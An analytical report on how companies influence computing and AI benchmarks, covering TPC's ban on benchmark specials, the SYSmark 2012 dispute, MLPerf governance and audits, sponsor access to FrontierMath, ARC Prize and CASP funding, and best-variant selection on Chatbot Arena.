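TPC-B is the best-documented case here of companies using a committee to get a test that suited them. They had a say in the council, and it adopted their design, which left out equipment they didn't sell. It's less clear that this helped incumbents, because Shanley doesn't identify these companies or say who was leading on TPC-A, the older test. The damage was limited because TPC-B was added alongside TPC-A instead of replacing it, so buyers could ignore it, and many did. At its peak TPC-B had results for 73 systems, and users and analysts never accepted it as widely as TPC-A.

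### Oracle, benchmark specials and the auditors

The TPC at first relied on companies to police one another. During 1990 and 1991 it turned its Technical Advisory Board into a body that investigated complaints about published results. The full council voted on the board's recommendations, and results in serious breach came off the official list. In June 1991 the council also adopted rules on advertising, which it has sometimes enforced with fines.

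In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database purely to inflate its TPC-A scores. It argued that a typical customer would never use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. Shanley grants that Oracle had a point, because the rules required commercially available software but did not mention features that existed only for the test.

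The accusation came from outside the council, although Oracle's rivals could have filed a complaint and had every reason to. A complaint would probably have failed, because the option broke no written rule. A committee of competitors can catch members who break its rules, but it also needs a way to notice gaps in the rules themselves.

In September 1993 the TPC banned "benchmark specials", which it defined as systems, products, technologies or pricing whose primary purpose is to improve TPC results without any matching real-world use. The ban took effect in June 1994. The TPC never ruled on whether Oracle's option was legitimate, and Oracle chose not to test it against the new rule. Oracle had withdrawn all its results by October but stayed a member.

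In late 1993 the council also created certified auditors, who had to approve a result before a company could submit or advertise it. Previously, the council could remove a bad result only after the advertisements had run and competitors had lost business. Shanley considers the auditors very effective but doesn't say how many results they rejected. The council still uses auditors, and its policies (TPC, 2024) require candidates to pass an exam and an interview and then serve an apprenticeship.

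### The walkout over SYSmark 2012

SYSmark, a benchmark for personal computers, runs everyday programs such as Microsoft Office and combines the results into an overall score. It belongs to the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), a non-profit consortium whose members in 2011 included Intel, AMD, Microsoft and Dell. On 21 June 2011 AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, resigned from BAPCo over the new version, SYSmark 2012. *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns* (Walton, 2011) reproduces the statements from both sides.

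AMD objected mainly to the weighting. According to CDRinfo's *AMD Will Not Endorse BAPCo's SYSmark 2012 Benchmark, BAPCo Responds*, AMD said that SYSmark 2012 contained 18 applications and 390 measurements, but seven applications and under 10% of the measurements dominated the score. Much of the score depended on file compression and on turning scanned pages into text, which AMD thought ordinary users rarely did. AMD also complained that the test virtually ignored the graphics processor. Its marketing chief, Nigel Dessau, claimed that misleading SYSmark results had caused governments worldwide to overspend by about $8 billion.

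AMD had an obvious interest in all this. Its new chips combined an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, and Walton judged them far better than Intel's at graphics. More weight on graphics would have raised AMD's scores. But Walton also found something to support the complaint: SYSmark 2012 used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, and both had newer versions that made use of the graphics processor. (With a two-year development cycle, BAPCo could easily have ended up with old browsers without meaning to favour anyone.)

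BAPCo replied that AMD had participated fully. It said that each member had one vote on any proposal, that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the development milestones, and that BAPCo had supported every proposal AMD made for SYSmark 2012. It denied AMD's claim that it had threatened to expel the company, and accused AMD of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Engadget's *BAPCo calls 'liar, liar' on AMD, Intel still its golden prince* misreported the voting figure as an "80 percent hand" in creating the benchmark. The article also mentioned that AMD had made a similar complaint in 2007.

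The voting figures don't show whether AMD was outvoted on the weights, so they are less damaging to AMD than they sound. If there were 50 milestones and AMD opposed only the one that fixed the weights, BAPCo could truthfully say that AMD had backed 98% of the work, even though AMD had lost the only vote it cared about. BAPCo's support for all of AMD's proposals is also inconclusive unless one of them concerned the weights. The minutes would presumably show what happened, but BAPCo kept them confidential.

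Nvidia and VIA left around the same time. Nvidia gave no reason. VIA, which also made PC processors, said the tests didn't reflect how people really used their computers, and asked for a more open process. Intel was then the only major maker of PC processors left in the consortium. CDRinfo described it as the only semiconductor maker left, but Samsung and Toshiba were still members.

Intel therefore had a say in SYSmark 2012, and its rivals believed that the design favoured it. The public statements don't show that Intel changed any decision. Running the same computers under AMD's preferred weights would at least have shown how much the weighting mattered, but neither side published such a comparison. The walkout alerted buyers to a possible problem, but it also removed Intel's likeliest opponents from any future vote.

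### Who runs MLPerf

MLPerf's founders came from Google, Baidu, Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley. They left out the kind of overall score that had caused trouble at BAPCo. Mattson (2019) gave three reasons in *ML Benchmark Design Challenges*: a single number would oversimplify, many companies enter only some of the tests, and buyers care about different ones. Because MLPerf publishes a separate result for each test, members don't have to agree on how to weight the tests, though they still have to agree on which ones to include.

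Nvidia has helped chair the training group throughout. The group's first chairs came from Google, Nvidia and the chip start-up Cerebras. MLCommons' *Training Working Group*, an older page, lists one chair from Facebook and one from Nvidia. In late 2025, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* listed one from Meta, formerly Facebook, and one from Nvidia. Nvidia's Shriya Rishab was still a co-chair when MLCommons (2026) announced the results of the June training round. The inference group, which tests trained models, has co-chairs from AMD and Dell.

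A chair can set agendas, but the consortium's founding plan tried to limit the power of narrow majorities. It called for two co-chairs in each group and favored what MLCommons called "grudging consensus" over 51–49 votes.

Only members and their test partners can submit results for official review, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists dues of $90,000 a year and a $90,000 joining fee for companies with at least 500 employees, and warns of increases from June 2025. Smaller companies pay $18,000 a year and $18,000 to join, and academics join free. Large public bodies and non-profits pay as much as large companies but get no vote. A government laboratory that buys thousands of chips can therefore take part in the discussions but cannot vote on the decisions, while the companies that sell the chips can.

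The dues are trivial compared with the cost of the hardware. The consortium has tried to reduce the hardware needed with GPT-OSS 20B, a training test that is built on a small OpenAI model and runs on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### How competitors check each other's MLPerf results

Before MLPerf publishes a round, every submitter can inspect all the others' code and results, and must review at least one other submission. MLPerf ranks companies by how many results they submitted and pairs them in that order, so those with the most results usually review each other. Submitters have a week to file objections, followed by two weeks of rulings and corrections.

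If the review committee can't agree, each company that submitted results gets one vote, even on an objection about its own entry. The justification given in the rules is a "balance of interests", since the company's competitors also vote. People with no entry in the round vote only to break a tie, and if none of them is available, a random number generator decides.

This balance depends on members having different interests. The June 2026 training round had 24 submitters, but only a few design AI chips. Many of the rest, including Dell and Supermicro, build servers around other companies' chips. MLPerf counts subsidiaries and affiliates as one voter, but it counts a chip maker's customers separately, and they may want to protect the scores of the systems they sell.

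Some of those customers also enter systems with AMD chips, so they aren't simply on Nvidia's side. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025) report in *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* that nine partners, including Dell and Supermicro, did so that November. The votes and deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether companies vote with their suppliers.

MLPerf also audits some inference results. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes an auditor logging in to the submitter's system, checking the hardware and software, and rerunning selected tests. The new result should normally fall within 2% of the original. To check whether the software is returning stored answers, the auditor can ask the submitter to remove part of the model. If the software is doing the computation, its answers become much worse but its speed hardly changes.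 The auditor can also ask for evidence that the submitter's shortcuts work on other models, which serves much the same purpose as the TPC's ban on benchmark specials.

Nvidia, the leading company, seems to have helped develop the guidelines and automated compliance tests. Jiang appears as an Nvidia engineer in a 2026 list of MLPerf contributors, and the documentation for the tests is in a folder called "nvidia". This is a potential conflict of interest, although rivals can read the same guidelines and test documentation.

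### Who supplied the tests in 2025 and 2026

*Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026), the announcement by MLPerf's head, credits the people who led each new inference test. The table combines those credits with the published accounts of the training tests. Leading a task force isn't quite the same as writing the reference code, so the last column gives the software the code is built on, where known.

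| Round | New test | Leading companies | Reference software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, November 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | AMD | Not stated |
| Inference, April 2026 | GPT-OSS 120B | Nvidia, with AMD | Not stated |
| Inference, April 2026 | Vision and language | Nvidia, with Shopify | Not stated |
| Inference, April 2026 | DLRMv3 (recommendations) | Meta | Not stated |
| Inference, April 2026 | Text-to-video | Nvidia and Krai | Not stated |
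| Inference, April 2026 | YOLOv11 (object detection) | Dell, with AMD | Not stated |
| Training, June 2026 | GPT-OSS 20B | AMD and Nvidia, with NIT University | AMD's Primus |
| Training, June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated | Nvidia's NeMo |

Nvidia chaired or co-chaired the task forces for three of the five new inference tests. The 2024 rules allowed at most two new tests per round, so either the rules had changed by then or the group set them aside. Nvidia is also helping to develop a future test, MLPerf Endpoints, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*.

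AMD's role has grown, too. Llama 3.1 8B was the first MLPerf training test whose development it led. For GPT-OSS 20B, MLCommons (2026) says the reference code supports both companies' chips and the task force chose the target quality after extensive runs on both. Having two direct competitors test the same draft is a practical check on each of them, but it does less for a company whose chips weren't tested.

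### Whether the choice of tests explains Nvidia's lead

Nvidia reported the fastest training time on all seven tests it listed for June 2026. Nothing in MLPerf's rules, its announcements or the chip makers' reports links that lead to the choice of tests. AMD led or helped to lead work on two of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, so any influence Nvidia had over the selection could explain at most part of its lead.

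AMD's figures from November 2025 allow a rough check on whether leading a test's development brings an advantage. AMD's newest chip trailed two Nvidia platforms by 6% and 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, a test whose development AMD had led, and by 3% and 6% on an older test that it hadn't led. Overall, AMD did no better on its own test. The figures cover one company in one round, and AMD chose the comparisons, so they can't rule out a small effect.

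The comparison also covers only systems that used 8-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's own entries that round used a 4-bit format, which trades precision for speed. AMD argued that 4-bit training wasn't ready for real use, but MLPerf accepts it if the trained model reaches the required quality. A rule like that can affect results as much as the choice of model.

MLPerf measures training by the total time a system takes to reach the target quality, which rewards larger systems. Mattson called this the "least bad choice", because companies could raise the obvious alternative, examples processed per second, in ways that made training slower overall. In one of his examples, a system with one chip takes ten minutes and a system with four chips takes eight, so the larger system wins despite using more than three times as much chip time. MLPerf publishes the number of chips so that buyers can allow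 for this, but headlines about the fastest time usually omit it. The measure dates from MLPerf's early years, and Mattson's reasons for it have nothing to do with favouring Nvidia, but it benefits any company that can use 8,192 chips on one test.

The tests that the working groups rejected would provide better evidence. If Nvidia did worse on those than on the accepted tests, that would be a reason for suspicion. Checking this would require the working groups' minutes, as well as scores on tests that never went into use.

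### Voting, audit and exit

| | TPC | BAPCo in 2011 | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The full council decides complaints about results | One vote per member on proposals | Consensus first, then one vote per submitter on disputed results |
| Audit | A certified auditor approves every result before publication | Neither side mentioned one | Rivals review all entries, and auditors rerun some inference results |
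| Exit | Oracle withdrew its results but stayed a member | AMD, Nvidia and VIA resigned | Companies skip tests or whole rounds and remain members |

Equal votes protected members less than they might appear to. AMD had the same vote as Intel and still felt that its only remedy was to leave, while the TPC's vote on its second benchmark gave one group of sellers what they wanted over the objections of the rest. The TPC's auditors can stop a bad result without a majority, but they only check whether a company has followed the rules of a test. An auditor in 1991 would have had to approve TPC-B results that followed the rules, however misleading the benchmark's design was.

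Opting out is easier in MLPerf than it was in BAPCo. A company can skip a test, and so avoid a bad score, without giving up its membership or explaining why. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Nvidia was the only platform with a result for every model in the April 2026 round. Google didn't enter its current AI chip. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the set, and said only that it intended to submit results in future. Buyers see only a missing result, which might mean the chip is slow, the software isn't ready, or the company thinks the test is unfair.

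## Who pays for the next benchmark

MLCommons charges every company dues on a published scale. A university group or small non-profit that wants to build an AI benchmark usually has to find a sponsor instead, and the two sides often settle the terms in private. The leading developers are natural sponsors because they have plenty of money and need new tests.

### What a sponsor can get for its money

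Even a sponsor that never sees a benchmark's questions helps decide which subjects have benchmarks, and so what developers compete on. This influence is hard to trace because nobody keeps a list of proposed benchmarks that were never funded.

A contract may go further and let the sponsor own the test items and decide who else sees them. It may also give the sponsor early access to the questions and answers, so the company can test its unreleased models whenever it likes while its rivals wait for the benchmark's makers to test theirs. Even without training on any of the items, the company can benefit because its engineers can test often and see which changes to a model are working.

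Some sponsors also require the makers to keep quiet about who is paying, so the public assumes the benchmark is independent. Other sponsors get only goodwill, but even that could influence the benchmark, because makers who hope for a second grant may be reluctant to publish a test on which their sponsor does badly. No contract would record this influence, so any sign of it would have to come from the benchmark's design and scores.

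OpenAI's deal with Epoch AI over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath gave OpenAI ownership and access, and included a period of confidentiality. ARC Prize, which makes reasoning puzzles, took donations from five labs and offered some donors an advisory role. Google DeepMind helped sustain CASP, a scientific contest that DeepMind's software had made famous.

### OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath

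FrontierMath consists of original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. This makes marking easy, but it also makes the answers valuable, because a model that had memorised them could score full marks without doing any mathematics.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, after recruiting more than 60 mathematicians to write the problems. Nat Friedman, an investor, had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that it approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models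 and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" in a footnote to an updated version of its paper. When it unveiled o3, OpenAI announced that the model had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

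The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see them. Epoch published those details only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the arrangement.

The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret. According to the LessWrong post, they knew nothing of OpenAI's involvement, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch conceded that "many" of them hadn't known about OpenAI. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from naming the company but allowed it to say that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for many of the mathematicians not knowing that any company was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the group should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the people writing the problems.

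Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders would struggle to check even a written promise like this, and it doesn't clearly cover using the problems to compare versions of a model during development. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, which, if true, would rule out such comparisons.

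A held-out set would have made these assurances less important, but Epoch hadn't finished one when OpenAI announced its 25.2% score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on held-out problems.

OpenAI had input into FrontierMath, and its money affected the design. It paid for the 300 problems that make up Tiers 1 to 3, then commissioned a harder set, which became Tier 4. Epoch's account doesn't mention OpenAI choosing topics or rejecting problems, although "technical expertise" could cover many kinds of advice.

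### Whether access raised OpenAI's scores

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* presented the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely. The evidence that the missing 15 points came from OpenAI's access to the answers is poor. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the December launch that the higher score depended on "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used unusually large amounts of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that the released version used less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested.

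The two scores also come from different problem sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This difference could explain only part of the drop. OpenAI's score of 25.2% means about 45 solved problems. If the larger set contained all 180 and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the additions, it would still have scored about 16%, well above the 10% that Epoch found. Even if access explained all 45 solutions, something else must have changed between the two tests. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may also have used a better harness.

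A more direct test is to compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI could see with its scores on held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and nothing for the other 20. The newer Tier 4 arrangement is safer because, in the lower tiers, OpenAI could in principle have worked out the 53 missing solutions from the questions.

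Epoch AI published results for three OpenAI models. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5 Pro come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which combined two runs.

| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
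| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, because over-fitting should raise a model's score on the problems OpenAI could see, and GPT-5.2 Pro did much worse on those than on the held-out problems. But if the two groups were equally hard for the model, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems in Tier 4 are therefore probably easier, and that difference in difficulty could hide an advantage from OpenAI's access to the others.

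Scores for a rival model on the same two groups of problems would help show whether OpenAI's access raised its score. If a Google model solved 50% of the held-out problems but only 5% of the problems OpenAI could see, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the latter would look suspiciously high. If the Google model also solved 18% of them, the suspicion would mostly disappear. Epoch's announcements give separate scores for the two groups only for OpenAI's models.

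In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems OpenAI had solutions to than on the 53 held-out problems. Epoch found that this difference wasn't statistically significant either, but with so few held-out problems, the result is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. If the model's true ability on all 290 problems were the 42% it scored on the held-out ones, access to the solutions would have added about eight points to its overall score of 50%, but the data are too limited to show whether it did.

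All of these results also come from a faulty version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, correcting 135 and removing 12. That many errors could affect the comparison in either direction.

The corrections might also help settle whether there was leakage. Where the old answer key was wrong, a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy would be more likely to repeat the wrong answer than one that had worked the problem out. If OpenAI's models matched the wrong answers much more often than their rivals did, that would be far better evidence of leakage than a high score.

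OpenAI's access is proven, but there is no proof that it improved OpenAI's scores. The access was exclusive, which would have been unfair to rivals even if it had made no difference to the scores. The results also had commercial value to OpenAI, which advertised GPT-5.2 Thinking's 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3 as a new state of the art.

### Epoch's terms after FrontierMath

After the criticism, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It seems to have kept the promise to publish. The GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro announcements explain what OpenAI could see, and the benchmark's page has a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

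Epoch also disclosed that xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025 and gave it computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems. The payment didn't get xAI a flattering result, but it covered a single evaluation of a finished model, so it's a weaker test of Epoch's independence than a contract to build a benchmark.

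The terms for Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, were different. It uses problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. A Schmidt Sciences grant funded the 14-problem pilot described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch offered paid access to the verifiers and promised everyone the same terms.

By the full launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can check its models' attempts without sending them to Epoch. This could help with development, so OpenAI may still have an advantage in practice. But its rivals can buy the same thing, Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and an editorial board of three mathematicians decides which problems are important enough to include. There is also no answer key to leak, because nobody knew the answers when Epoch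 chose the problems. A buyer whose model finds a solution has to tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

OpenAI therefore went from owning the questions to being a customer, which removes most of its formal control. But the people who run a benchmark with one paying customer still have a reason to keep that customer happy.

In September 2026 Epoch added a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names no sponsor. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68, and the code for running the test is public. Google, a leading developer, had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, the language the benchmark uses to check proofs, which made the test cheaper to build.

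OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, two of them also from OpenAI, solved none. Epoch then gave only GPT-6 Astra extra attempts, which brought the total compute cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch didn't count the extra solutions in the score. The announcement doesn't mention who paid for the extra compute. It's a large sum for a non-profit to spend on one company's unreleased model.

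### ARC Prize's promise to work with OpenAI

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024 it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had scored 5%.

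ARC Prize announced the o3 result together with OpenAI, which had nearly beaten the foundation's current test. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation wrote that it was excited to work with "the OpenAI team and others" on designing its next benchmarks.

It's not clear how much OpenAI contributed, and the timing limits what it could have changed. ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022, and the foundation had already started on a third benchmark with a completely new format. If OpenAI tried to get an easier successor, it failed, since the version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

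The o3 test led to one rule change. Because the high-compute run had been so expensive, the foundation began to require a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside every score. OpenAI prompted this change by how it chose to run its model, without needing any say in the rules. The requirement made expensive results, including OpenAI's own, look less impressive.

### What ARC Prize's donors received

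ARC Prize (2025) announced on 4 November that five AI labs were sponsoring its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The announcement showed them only as logos, but ARC Prize's homepage from around that time listed five labs among its supporters: Ndea, xAI, Google, Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

The amounts for Google, Nous and Prime Intellect come from the foundation's donation page, ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*. The other two are less certain because they come from a conference organiser's directory, AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation* (2026), which lists them as "reported contributions".

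| Lab | Donation |
|---|---|
| Ndea | $2 million |
| xAI | $1 million |
| Google | $100,000 |
| Nous Research | $25,000 |
| Prime Intellect | $10,000 |

If these figures are right and complete, Ndea and xAI gave about 96% of the money from labs. Ndea belongs to François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, and Mike Knoop, who co-founded the prize with him. The foundation described the gifts as its "first external donations" from AI labs, although Ndea's share came from its own founders' company.

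ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation earmarked the donations for more and better games, the software that runs them, and helping researchers use the benchmark. It promised that donations would not affect how it tested models or verified their scores. Under its published policy, no sponsor gets unpublished test data or "future benchmark designs", however much it gives. ARC Prize says staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing it or publishing its results.

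But the donation page offers donors something close to what the policy forbids. Select donors "may join advisory groups, contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and significant contributors may be invited to join the board or take an advisory role. The two documents could be compatible if advisers discuss only general aims, such as whether the next test should measure memory or planning. Even then, advisers would have a say in what to measure, which is the first and perhaps most important design decision. A lab that learned this early could start training for it before its rivals.

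The foundation has an academic panel to audit its testing process, oversee how it uses its hidden test sets, and help write guidance on good practice. The panel's first four members were Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. They could catch a score that favoured a donor, but the announcement doesn't give them the job of reviewing a donor's advice on what the next benchmark should test.

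I found no sign that any outside donor has taken up the offer. According to ARC Prize, the board in June 2026 was still Chollet, Knoop and the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, so two of the three board members run the largest reported donor. If Ndea ever entered a model, both founders would have to leave decisions about testing it to Kamradt and the staff. The rule doesn't stop them from designing a benchmark that Ndea might later enter, and extending it to benchmark design would be hard because the whole series is based on Chollet's ideas.

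The foundation had begun work on ARC-AGI-3's basic design at least ten months before it announced the labs' donations, so the money can't explain that design, although it could have affected which games the designers added later. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which isn't among the five donor labs, had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 with a particularly powerful set-up. The donors may have had input, but no public evidence shows that they changed a decision or that the result favoured them.

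### CASP after its public grant ended

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is older than any of these AI benchmarks and works differently. Every two years, laboratories supply proteins and other molecules whose shapes they have measured but not yet published. Competing teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020, the predictions of DeepMind's AlphaFold2 were often about as accurate as experiments, which made both AlphaFold2 and CASP famous.

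For years, CASP depended on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. AI Analytics' *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a copy of the official record, lists $638,990 for 2023 and an end date of 31 May 2025. Google DeepMind then gave the contest about a year's funding.

The developer of the best-known system was now paying for the test, and its interests were clear, which would normally be a strong reason to suspect the next design. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, was also on the contest's scientific advisory board, listed under Google DeepMind. But the board has seven members, including David Baker, whose laboratory builds competing software, and nothing indicates that Jumper's seat was tied to the funding.

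The contest went ahead in 2026, and CASP (2026) chose categories where current AI methods do badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and molecules that switch between several shapes. It stopped asking third parties to estimate the accuracy of single-protein predictions because teams' estimates for their own models had become reliable. In their call for new molecules, the CASP organisers told laboratories that a molecule is probably too easy for the contest if AlphaFold3 can model it well.

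A rule like that works against the sponsor's own model. If AlphaFold3 and a rival program each predicted 70 of 100 candidate molecules correctly, with 55 in common, keeping only the 30 that AlphaFold3 got wrong would give AlphaFold3 a score of zero and the rival 15 out of 30. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the rule is informal and many competitors build on AlphaFold, so they are likely to fail on the same molecules.

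DeepMind could still have benefited in other ways. A newer, unreleased model might have done well where AlphaFold3 failed. The new categories also include problems that matter for designing drugs, which is the business of Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, but university researchers and other drug companies care about those problems too. CASP said it made the change because progress had levelled off in several areas in its 2024 round, and those results came before the public grant ended. DeepMind's money therefore probably didn't cause the change.

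CASP also has protections that FrontierMath lacked at first. Assessors can't compete in the categories they judge, and the molecules come from many laboratories, so a sponsor doesn't own the questions. The organisers also plan to apply the previous round's scoring criteria alongside any new ones where possible. Outsiders could then see whether a change in scoring favoured anyone, but not whether a change in the choice of molecules did.

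The contest's current funding is harder to establish. Its 2026 page shows only the funders' logos, with no amounts or conditions, and a standard notice at the bottom still credits the National Institutes of Health. If DeepMind's year of support began soon after the grant ended, it would have run out around the middle of the 2026 round, so someone must have paid for the rest. The Protein Structure Prediction Center counted contributions from 186 groups, so participation didn't collapse.

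DeepMind's interest in CASP may be fading. In 2026 it disbanded the AlphaFold team and moved some of its staff to Gemini, while Jumper left for Anthropic, as Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports. The company now has less reason to influence CASP, but also less reason to pay for another round.

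## Private testing and unequal access to evaluation data

OpenAI got its copy of the FrontierMath problems under a contract. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, developers can collect test questions just by entering models. Visitors supply new questions every day, which makes the test hard to memorise. But the site's operators have to keep deciding which models to show visitors, how often to show them, and when to remove them. Over time, those decisions can favour the developers that use the site most.

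### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle. The project became a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and is now called Arena.

Simply counting wins would penalise models that happened to face strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j:

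P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in three battles out of four. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never been paired, as long as they have opponents in common. The leaderboard shows the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of battles.

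The formula works well if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs and every model has faced similar prompts. The main criticism of the site is that its rules undermined both conditions.

### Meta's 27 private models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million battles on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The site's public records leave out private tests, in which a developer enters an unreleased model under a code name. To find these tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had made them.

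"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta models were on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Meta was also about to release its Llama 4 models, so a different three-month period might have put another company at the top.

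Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Singh and colleagues object mainly that, after testing, a developer could publish the score of its best variant and withdraw the others, and readers had no way of knowing how many it had tried.

Llama 4 made this practice look worse because Meta's entry on the public leaderboard turned out to be an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). It then added the standard version to the site and promised to update its rules.

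### What a developer gains by picking its best variant

Suppose a developer enters several equally good variants and keeps the highest score. Chance variation in the votes gives each score a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.5s too high with 10 variants and about 2.0s too high with 27, so the gain grows slowly as variants are added.

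More votes make s smaller. It falls with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve it. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established scores, s is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. That gives the following average inflation:

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
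| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Small differences in score can move a model several places on a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their employer, Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. A developer that published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models.

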